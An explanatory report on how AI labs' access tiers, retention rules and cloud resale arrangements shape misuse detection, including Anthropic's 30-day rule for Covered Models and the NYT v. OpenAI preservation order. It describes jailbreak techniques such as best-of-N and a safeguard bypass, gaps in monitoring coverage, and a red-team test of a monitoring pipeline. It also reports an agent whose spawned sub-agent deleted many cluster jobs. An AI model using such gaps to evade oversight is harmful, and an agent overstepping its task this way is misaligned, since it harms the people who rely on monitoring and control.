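# How pricing and access tiers affect an AI lab's ability to detect misuse

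## What a provider can see in each access tier

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train large language models and sell access to them over the internet. The same model is usually available through several access tiers, each with its own price, contract, identity checks and data terms. A student uses a free chat app, and someone else pays monthly for the same app with higher limits. A software firm sends requests from its own code through an API (application programming interface) and pays by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. A bank buys seats for its staff, or rents the model from Amazon, Google or Microsoft along with its other computing services.

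Some people on every access route misuse models to write malware, run scams or seek help with weapons. Labs forbid this and try to catch it. How much a lab can catch depends on what it can see, and the access tier determines most of that before the first request arrives. The tier determines how well the lab knows the user, what text the lab stores and for how long, which company holds that text, and who may read it. Larger customers can often negotiate for the lab to see less. In June 2026, Anthropic limited this option for its most capable models, and Amazon and Google now apply versions of those limits on their own clouds.

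### From the first classifier to a ban

Monitoring happens in stages, and a tier can remove some of them. The first stage runs while the model is answering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes safety classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to recognise one kind of violation each. Several can run on a conversation at once. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that guides the model's behaviour) or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Similarly, OpenAI can hold back a streamed answer in its API while it runs further checks, and if the check fails, the user never sees any text.

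The provider then stores some or all of the traffic in an abuse monitoring log, which it keeps for a limited time to find misuse. OpenAI's logs may contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs.

Providers need the log for cross-request detection, which means finding misuse by analysing activity across requests, sessions or accounts. Requests to tidy up a script or translate a persuasive paragraph look harmless individually, but may look suspicious if one account sends three hundred over a weekend. Anthropic looks for such patterns with hierarchical summarisation, in which a system summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to find account-level problems. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and compare their own data with outside reports of attacks.

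Human review comes late in the process and covers only a small part of the traffic. Reviewers at Microsoft can open a customer's text only when the monitoring system has flagged it or when it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They look it up by request number from secured workstations, after a team manager approves the access. Anthropic has similar rules for what it calls Covered Models, whose capabilities trigger extra retention and review. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after a flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

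The last stage is enforcement. If an organisation using GPT-5 through the API repeatedly crosses OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI sends it an error and a warning email, and cuts off access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Anthropic's measures range from warnings to closing the account.

Providers differ on whether they log traffic from the start or only after a first flag, and Google does both. On Google Cloud, Google may log a customer's prompts to its ordinary models once its classifiers have detected suspicious activity. For the Gemini API, which Google offers to developers separately from its cloud platform, Google's *Abuse monitoring* states that all prompts, context and outputs are kept for 55 days. If investigators learn of a new trick for hiding malware requests inside innocent-looking ones, a full log lets them search the past few weeks of traffic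 for it. If logging starts only after a flag, they can search only the traffic that a classifier already found suspicious, where a new trick is least likely to appear.

### Accounts held directly with the lab

A lab sees content most fully in chat accounts, whether free or paid. The conversation happens in the lab's own app, one account is usually one person, and the lab stores the text anyway because users want to come back to it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the same retention periods for its Free plan and its paid individual plans, Pro and Max. A chat stays until the user deletes it, and Anthropic then removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. If an automated system flags the chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. When Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for Covered Models, it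 told individual users that nothing would change for them, since it was already keeping what they wrote. A Claude subscription therefore buys no extra privacy from monitoring, and if anything it tells the lab slightly more about the user, because the payment leaves a record.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) treated free and paid use differently. Human reviewers could read and annotate what people sent through the free tier, while Google did not use paid traffic to improve its products. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the paid rules also covered free use. The human review was for product quality, and Google disconnected the text from the account before reviewers saw it, which made it hard for them to police misuse.

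A lab knows less about who is using its metered API. The customer is a developer or a business with a billing account, and the text comes from that customer's software, often on behalf of somebody else. OpenAI logs this traffic by default for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it needs the data to prevent harm. Anthropic's default is less clear. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as it stood in June 2026, says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its *API and data retention*, as it stood on 4 December 2026, says the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. Both could be true if 30 days is a maximum and most text is kept for much less time, if at all, but a customer could not work out from the two statements how far back Anthropic's investigators can look.

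Enterprise seats resemble the consumer app but are covered by a contract with the user's employer. The employer creates and removes the accounts, typically through single sign-on, so the lab can identify the company, and the company can identify the person using each account. At Anthropic, the ordinary chat interfaces of the Team and Enterprise plans are not eligible for zero data retention. Chats are kept for as long as the customer's settings allow, unless a user deletes them sooner. Qualified Enterprise customers can get zero data retention for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a separate arrangement.

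Zero data retention (ZDR) is mostly an API option. The provider does not store prompts or responses after answering, with stated exceptions. OpenAI offers two versions, and both require its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs but leaves other storage unchanged, so product features that save conversations still do. OpenAI's ZDR also keeps content out of those logs, and it forces the "store" setting off on the two main text endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests. Under either version, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its own users follow OpenAI's policies.

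Under ZDR, the lab is left with the live classifier and its verdicts. Anthropic keeps ZDR customers' classifier results to enforce its rules, and it may keep text that its systems flag. The lab cannot re-examine text that the classifier let through, because that text is not kept. OpenAI compensates by intervening earlier. Its *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its models with strong hacking ability, describes blocking individual requests as an additional measure for ZDR organisations, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer.

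Vetted access is limited to approved people and organisations, and it is the tier where the lab knows most about its users. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme for security work, each approval covers one person or service, using one model in one product, within one workspace or project. For GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, customers must also register the network addresses they will send requests from. Approval does not exempt customers from monitoring, since ZDR requires a separate approval. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same 30-day rule to them as to Fable, the generally available version with more safeguards. On Google Cloud, vetting increases logging. Ordinary use of recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models falls outside Google's strictest monitoring terms,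 but those terms apply once a customer switches on access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

### Models bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft

Data-protection law distinguishes the party that decides why and how to use personal data from the data processor, which handles the data on that party's behalf. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the processor may be either the lab or the cloud company. Anthropic is the processor for its own API, Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud), Claude in Microsoft Foundry, and a version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages. The cloud company is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's main service for renting models, and for the version on Google Cloud that Google manages. When a firm buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic therefore handles its prompts only if the firm uses Claude Platform on AWS.

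Amazon changed its data rules for Bedrock within a few months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that, at the model's launch, customers had to accept a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, to be kept for 30 days and open to human review. With earlier Claude models, the data had stayed inside Amazon's systems. By 23 November 2026, AWS's *Data retention* listed the sharing setting as a legacy option and stated that Amazon does not currently share content with model makers. Amazon now keeps the text of Fable requests for up to 30 days. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated systems analyse all of it and that Amazon staff may read what the classifiers flag.

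Anthropic requires the review on Bedrock, and Amazon carries it out. This is real oversight, and Amazon may do it well. But if a group split its requests evenly between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company would see only half of the group's activity unless the two shared information.

OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud have worked this way for longer. Microsoft hosts them in its own environment, and OpenAI cannot see the prompts or the answers. Microsoft's automated systems look for signs of abuse. If they find any, they may select a sample of the customer's text for review. Large customers can apply for a modified form of monitoring in which Microsoft does not store their text for human review and no one reads it, though software may still check each request as it is processed. As of July 2025, Microsoft warned customers considering this option that detection "may be less accurate"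 without human review, but gave no figure.

Microsoft's retention period for the text is hard to establish. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's customer forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that a sentence giving 30 days for all prompts and outputs no longer appeared on the company's privacy page. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, replied that the period was up to 30 days. The May 2026 version of the privacy page has no figure.

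Monitoring on Google Cloud depends as much on the customer's contract as on the model. Google's standard monitoring, which logs flagged prompts, applies to customers who accepted the online terms. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default. This is the clearest case of a provider seeing less of a larger customer's use, and having a negotiated contract is not evidence that the customer is less likely to have a bad actor inside it.

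Google treats the strongest models from other companies more strictly. It labels them "Advanced AI", logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and lets both its own tools and the model maker's analyse the log. The label covers Claude Fable and Mythos and four families of OpenAI models. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer who wants zero retention for the OpenAI models needs OpenAI's approval, even though Google holds the log. Google's and Anthropic's accounts of Claude may conflict. Google tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must enable sharing of the data with Anthropic, while Anthropic states that the data stays within the cloud provider's environment. Google's statement names only the models released in June, so it may be left over from a rule like the one Amazon dropped, though this is a guess.

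### Retention terms in late 2026

The table shows how long each company keeps text for abuse monitoring, according to its terms on the date listed. Several of these companies keep text longer when a classifier flags something or the law requires it.

| Route | Text kept for abuse monitoring | Who holds it | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI, 6 Nov 2026 |
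| OpenAI API, Modified Abuse Monitoring | None in the monitoring logs; product features may still store text | OpenAI, for those features | OpenAI, 6 Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI API, ZDR | None in the monitoring logs; "store" setting forced off on the main text endpoints | No one, on eligible endpoints | OpenAI, 6 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years | Anthropic | Anthropic, 10 Jul 2026 |
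| Claude API, models that are not Covered Models | Up to 30 days in the June text; none by default in the December text | Anthropic | Anthropic, 8 Jun 2026; Anthropic, 4 Dec 2026 |
| Claude API, ZDR | None after the answer, except flagged text, up to 2 years; classifier results kept | Anthropic, for the exceptions | Anthropic, 2 Nov 2026; Anthropic, 4 Dec 2026 |
| Covered Models, on the Claude API | All prompts and responses, 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic, 24 Nov 2026; Anthropic, 4 Dec 2026 |
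| Gemini API and AI Studio | All prompts, context and outputs, 55 days | Google | Google, 13 Feb 2026 |
| Google Cloud, Google's ordinary models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days; Master Agreement customers exempt by default | Google | Google, 23 Nov 2026 |
| Google Cloud, "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Stored in the customer's environment | Google, 23 Nov 2026 |
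| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Google | Google, 23 Nov 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | Samples of suspicious traffic; no period given in 2026, up to 30 days according to an employee in 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft, 1 May 2026; Singh, 24 Feb 2025 |
| Microsoft Foundry, modified abuse monitoring | None | No one | Microsoft, 1 May 2026 |
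| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Amazon | AWS, 23 Nov 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's proprietary models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Amazon | AWS, 4 Nov 2026 |

Comparing retention periods by length alone can mislead, because they cover different data. Google's 90 days is the longest standard window among the cloud companies here, but it covers only prompts that a classifier has already flagged. Keeping everything for 30 days is probably more useful to an investigator. The meaning of "zero data retention" (ZDR) also varies. Google says its Frontier Model logs meet ZDR standards for Master Agreement customers, even though the logs exist for up to 30 days, because they sit in the customer's environment and Google has no right to have people read them.

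These retention periods are largely separate from whether a provider trains on the data, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that the company does not train on business or API data by default, and treats retention as a separate control for customers who qualify. In OpenAI's list of API endpoints, the entry for ordinary chat requests is "No" under training and 30 days under abuse monitoring. For the endpoint that saves whole conversations, the training entry is also "No", but OpenAI keeps the text until the customer deletes it. Amazon warns that, with some models on Bedrock, it may retain text for safety review even when the customer has explicitly asked it not to store the response, and that the customer cannot retrieve the retained text.

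If an individual Claude user allows training, Anthropic can keep their chats for up to five years, but in a de-identified form that would be of little use for tracing an abusive account.

### One key, thousands of users

On the API, the account on record often does not belong to the person typing. For example, a company might build a tutoring app or a coding assistant that sends all its users' requests to the lab under a single API key, the credential that identifies the paying customer. With thirty days of logs, the lab can then see what people asked but not who asked it. This makes it hard to distinguish one user who spreads a suspicious project over forty requests from forty users who each make one odd request.

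Labs can trace misuse to individual end users if developers label their requests. OpenAI, for example, lets developers attach a safety identifier, a stable code for the end user, to each request. It advises them to create the code by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, so that they don't send OpenAI personal information. In cybersecurity cases, OpenAI can suspend the one user behind an identifier, but without identifiers it may suspend the whole organisation. That gives honest developers a strong reason to use identifiers, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. The identifiers' reliability depends on the developer's own sign-up process, and OpenAI has to ask developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

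Requests sometimes reach a lab through a gateway, a service that collects requests from many applications and passes them on to several labs. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its customers can send the provider a code that identifies the end user, so that the provider can act against one abuser without affecting everyone else. For Anthropic's version of this code, *Create User Profile* distinguishes between individuals who use a platform's product and companies to which the platform resells access to Claude. Those companies' end users may be two contracts away from the lab.

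*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who sends the request. These are generally three different parties, and any of them might be the adversary. Customer checks developed around large, identifiable clients who rent computing power for long jobs, so they are poorly suited to a fast stream of small requests generated by software. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing models in use and found that the technical basis for fifteen was already in commercial production, but that this readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Relying on the deployer's cooperation is a problem for API sales, because the deployer is often the only party who knows who the users are.

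## The case for letting the provider keep usage data

If a lab often cannot tell who is using its models, the text of the exchanges is its best evidence of misuse, and the simplest way to preserve that evidence is to store the text. Anthropic applied this reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It required 30-day retention of all traffic on these two models and on future models of similar or greater capability, whether customers bought them directly or through a cloud company. Customers who had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) had to accept the rule or do without the models.

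In a passage of its August 2026 Risk Report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential, which suggests that it believes its own argument, though the argument could be wrong.

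### What the rule changed

The rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention on the API, in Claude Code, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because Anthropic already stored chats from individual accounts and from the Team and Enterprise plans. The analyst firm Forrester's advice to corporate clients, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), warned that using either model voided a negotiated zero data retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out.

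Customers could limit the effect of the retention rule by separating their work. On Anthropic's own API, a bank can turn on retention in one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and use Fable 5 there while its other workspaces keep ZDR and use older models. On Microsoft's cloud, the bank needs a second Azure subscription to do the same. If a developer calls Fable 5 from a workspace without retention, Anthropic returns an error. An administrator has to change the setting and accept the terms, so a ZDR customer is unlikely to come under the rule by accident.

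Once retention is on, automated systems assess the stored text by default, and people can read it only through the controlled and recorded process described earlier. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It can keep flagged text for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

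Anthropic loosened its promises about human access within weeks. Under the June version of its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees could open a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and the reviewers' tools prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text. The July version gave a flag only as an example of when review might happen, and no longer mentioned the limits on exporting. The exception to deletion also changed, from text in a safety investigation to text flagged by automated systems, which is probably a larger category. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but a customer who relies on the July wording has fewer firm commitments to point to.

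Anthropic described the design in a white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Data Retention and Review*, which it placed in its Trust Center, an online library of security documents. It said the paper covers the threat model for the retained data and the privacy controls around it. According to Forrester, the paper also explains when Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days. The June and July versions of the help page referred readers to the paper, but Anthropic had removed the reference by late October.

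### Why a live classifier may not be enough

The argument for retention has four premises:

1. The worst misuse extends over many requests, sessions and accounts, and each request may look harmless.
2. Labs improve their detectors after they learn of new attacks, and they can run a new detector only over text they still have.
3. Classifiers make mistakes, and a reviewer needs to read the text to correct them.
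4. A thief with a company's credentials looks like the company, except that the activity is abnormal.

If these are true, a lab that discards each exchange after answering will miss some serious misuse, however good its live classifier is.

Anthropic's usual example of misuse across requests is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Even if the classifier blocks 299 attempts and passes only one, the attacker gets the answer. This example supports full retention less well than it first appears to, because Anthropic keeps classifier results even for ZDR customers, so 299 blocks from one account would be visible anyway. The stored text adds the one request that got through, which shows what the attacker obtained.

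Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a better example. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. None of these questions would necessarily trigger a classifier, so there may be no verdicts to add up. Axios reported her remarks as OpenAI was previewing a system that would keep ZDR in place. The two companies therefore agree that detection needs context over time, but disagree about whether the lab has to keep the text. Neither example shows how often a single request is enough to reveal misuse.

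Searching old logs is valuable because Anthropic plans for the possibility that someone will get past Fable 5's safeguards. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. A bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

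A narrower bypass surfaced within three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. The US government responded to their report with export controls, and both models went offline. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but this protects only future requests. Anthropic can also use the classifier to check whether anyone else used the technique before Amazon reported it, but only if it has stored the earlier traffic.

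Anthropic has also had to search old records on a much larger scale. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, says that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could search them with a newer model, Sonnet 5. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

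This is good evidence for keeping text, but not for a 30-day limit, because a 30-day log would have covered only the last month of the gap. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, one of the company's models caused an incident during testing in April 2026, and the company noticed about three months later, when it reviewed the transcripts. Neither case involved customers' data, but both suggest that labs can take much longer than a month to realise that they should be looking for something. Anthropic does not explain on its help pages why it chose 30 days, which looks more like a compromise with customers than an estimate of how long detection takes.

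False positives are a particular problem for Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless. At launch, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A request to find a vulnerability could come from an attacker or from the engineer who maintains the software. A category and a severity score will not distinguish them, but the text around the request may. Under zero data retention, Anthropic can keep the flagged text, but not the earlier, unflagged requests that might explain it. Stored text also helps Anthropic identify which harmless requests it keeps blocking, which benefits customers too.

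An incident inside Anthropic shows how hard it is to judge an event without a record. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) open-ended work on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that it meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no log. Without logs, a customer could have the same difficulty proving that a suspicious burst of activity was innocent.

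A human reviewer is needed, but they don't have to work for the lab. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announced a later scheme with customer-held logs, Anthropic wrote that human review still helps confirm misuse and clear false positives. It also accepted that many regulated customers need the reviewer to be one of their own staff.

Stolen credentials may be the most persuasive reason for a customer to accept monitoring. A thief who has a company's API key passes as the company and gets its access tier, including zero data retention (ZDR) if the company has it. According to rud.is's summary of the August Risk Report, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts and keys against the customer's own systems, data, employees or customers, and caught several of them only by looking across many requests. The blogger considers this a better-grounded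 reason than Anthropic's more prominent one about attack campaigns, and compares it to the ordinary practice of keeping security logs.

A provider could detect some thefts of API keys without stored prompts. A key that suddenly sends ten times its usual traffic from an unfamiliar network address is suspicious whatever the requests contain. The text of the prompts matters more when the thief stays within the customer's normal volume. Keeping records also does not guarantee that the provider will notice a theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They had used the key to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time. The contractors worked through a vendor's system rather than the ordinary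 API, so the case is only a loose comparison.

Most of the case for keeping the text applies whether the lab or someone else keeps it. The lab's particular advantage is that it can compare accounts belonging to different customers. If an attacker spreads a project over keys stolen from five companies, each company may see only a few odd requests, but the lab could connect them. Anthropic has this advantage only where it holds the data, and it no longer holds the data on Bedrock.

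### Capability as the trigger

The June rule depends on the model, not the customer's tier. Anthropic can designate a model as a Covered Model when its capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The policies then "follow the model" everywhere Anthropic offers it.

Letting the provider keep usage data makes sense if the harm from a successful attack depends mainly on what the model can do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also found that Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a gene therapy research task it had not trained them for. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, and its added safeguards keep most users away from these abilities.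 Someone who defeats those safeguards gains much more than someone who defeats a weaker model's, whatever the account's price plan. If large customers were exempt from data retention, attackers would also learn whose credentials are most worth stealing.

The same reasoning explains why Anthropic left older models under their existing agreements. By Anthropic's definition, those models lack the jump in capability that justified overriding contracts. This also let customers who could not accept retention keep using Claude through the older models.

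But the misuse that Anthropic has documented happened mostly on those older models. Its September threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and, with one exception, no Fable or Mythos-class model. This is not a fair test of the rule, because Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period and the rule is aimed at rarer, more damaging attacks. It does show how much misuse the rule leaves out. When Anthropic examined the one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report on Fable 5, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the older Haiku 4.5. An attacker who needs only that level of help can use a model outside the rule, and if the account has ZDR, investigators will have little to search afterwards.

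The list of Covered Models grew to six when Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. As of December, 30-day retention remains the default for all of them. The older form of ZDR, which Anthropic now calls Legacy ZDR, is unavailable for these models unless the company expressly authorises it. Anthropic does so temporarily for some eligible customers who are waiting to move to customer-held logs. Those customers can use Fable with ZDR for their own internal applications, but Anthropic can withdraw the permission, including in response to misuse. The default applies to everyone, but exceptions to it again depend on the customer's status.

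### The risk of the log itself

A month of a bank's requests may contain source code, legal advice and details of unfixed security holes. Thieves would want this data, and once the lab has stored it, a court can demand it or the lab can find new uses for it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* cites The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, in which a court made the company keep chats it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

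Anthropic limits how much text it keeps, who can read it and what the company may do with it. It automatically deletes most of the log after 30 days. Eligible organisations can also manage their own encryption keys and get audit logs of access to their data. These measures make a large leak less likely and less damaging, but 30 days of text is still worth stealing, and a legal order can override the deletion schedule.

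Anthropic promised at launch that it would not train new Claude models on the data or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety. That left open whether it could train a misuse detector. Its consumer privacy policy allows it to use flagged conversations to improve its detection of violations, including through training. Business customers have separate terms, and for the API Anthropic now says more broadly that it never trains models on retained data without the customer's express permission.

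Outsiders can check only part of this. A customer can confirm its own retention setting, and customers with access audit logs should be able to see when someone opens their data. Anyone can compare versions of the policy if someone has saved the old ones. Anthropic also publishes figures on legal requests for data and on some of its enforcement, such as 12,614 reports of known child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, but these figures do not show how well the retention system works. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed its criteria for calling activity a cyberattack or unsafe, or published an independent audit of its newer, customer-held design.

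According to rud.is, Anthropic let a staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking the pipeline that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. A similar test of the customer log, with published results, would give customers better evidence than another revision of the help page.

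## The case for zero data retention

Many of the customers affected by Anthropic's June rule wanted no log at all, however well guarded. Banks, hospitals, law firms and the software vendors that serve them often argue that a model provider should answer a request and keep nothing. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* contrasts the promise "we won't train on your data" with the promise "we don't have your data". A customer can rely on the second even if the provider later rewrites its policy or loses a court case.

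### Secrecy, promises and breaches

Lawyers and doctors owe their clients and patients confidentiality, and banks have similar duties. If a lawyer pastes a draft settlement into a prompt and the lab stores it, a company the client never hired then has a copy, and one of its reviewers may open it if a classifier flags it. In a court filing about its logs, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that businesses trust it with trade secrets and legally privileged information.

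Privacy law probably restricts storage less than *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) suggests. The article reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt Anthropic's newest models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But the GDPR lets a data processor store personal data under a suitable contract. For American health data, Anthropic offers an arrangement called HIPAA readiness, after the US health privacy law, in which it may keep the data under encryption, access controls and audit logging. Anthropic tells customers with patient data that they do not also need zero data retention.

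If a hospital's programmers use Claude Code with a key from Anthropic's developer console, the health-data contract covers them only when zero data retention (ZDR) is on. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality depends on who is allowed to read a document, and encryption and audit logs don't determine that.

A bank can decide for itself whether to accept a lab's new retention terms, but a software vendor has also made promises to its own clients. A legal research company that sends its customers' questions to OpenAI's API has to tell those customers how long anyone will keep the questions. OpenAI told the court that such companies rely on its retention terms when they do this. If a lab sets a longer retention period for a new model, the vendor must avoid the model, renegotiate with its clients, or break its promises to them.

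Retained logs can also be stolen. A lab's log holds text from thousands of organisations, which makes it a richer target than most of those organisations' own logs. Some material loses its value after a single leak. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. If those questions leaked, developers could train on them and the scores would mean little.

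ZDR reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The lab's computers still have to process the text to produce a response, and Anthropic briefly holds data derived from prompts in memory so that repeated prompts run faster. An intruder in the live system could copy traffic as it passed through, but not traffic from last month.

### The preservation order in The New York Times v. OpenAI

Keeping a promise to delete text after 30 days also depends on the courts. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their models, and other news organisations joined in. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs, which might show whether the chatbot was giving users copies of the articles.

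In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but on 13 May she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). This included chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase and data that privacy laws might have required it to erase.

Wang was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their chats to hide it. OpenAI replied that the news organisations had no evidence of this and had implicitly admitted that at least 99.994% of the data had nothing to do with their claims. It also pointed out that API customers cannot pick out individual logs to delete, so the theory did not fit the API. Wang kept the API logs under the order anyway. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and called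 Wang's reasoning a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Whether the order covered a customer depended on its access tier. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team as covered, along with API use without a ZDR agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and ZDR use of the API were exempt. Enterprise was exempt because the judge clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded it, and she could have decided otherwise. ZDR customers did not depend on her decision, because OpenAI had no text of theirs to preserve.

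A vendor on the ordinary API had no such protection. It may have told its clients that OpenAI would delete their text within 30 days, but the court order, issued in a lawsuit about newspaper articles, prevented OpenAI from doing so for more than four months. In a letter sent the day after the order, OpenAI (2025) complained that it would have to disregard contractual and regulatory commitments to businesses and others. The software developer Simon Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a massive competitive disadvantage, since paying API customers could switch to a provider that could still honor its retention terms.

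OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The company still had to save new output from accounts linked to web domains that the news organisations had named. It also had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In October 2025, OpenAI described what remained as limited user data from April to September, stored securely and accessible only to a small legal and security team.

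Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a different set of conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) described these 20 million ChatGPT conversations as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business (formerly Team) and API customers. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, it also excluded temporary and deleted chats, and OpenAI had removed personally identifiable information. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported that Stein affirmed the decision in January 2026, finding that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the documents' relevance.

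In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they dated from before OpenAI had a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, called these conversations "recently discovered". The phrase suggests that the full extent of the stored data was still unclear more than two years into the case, which is a concern for anyone relying on a deletion schedule.

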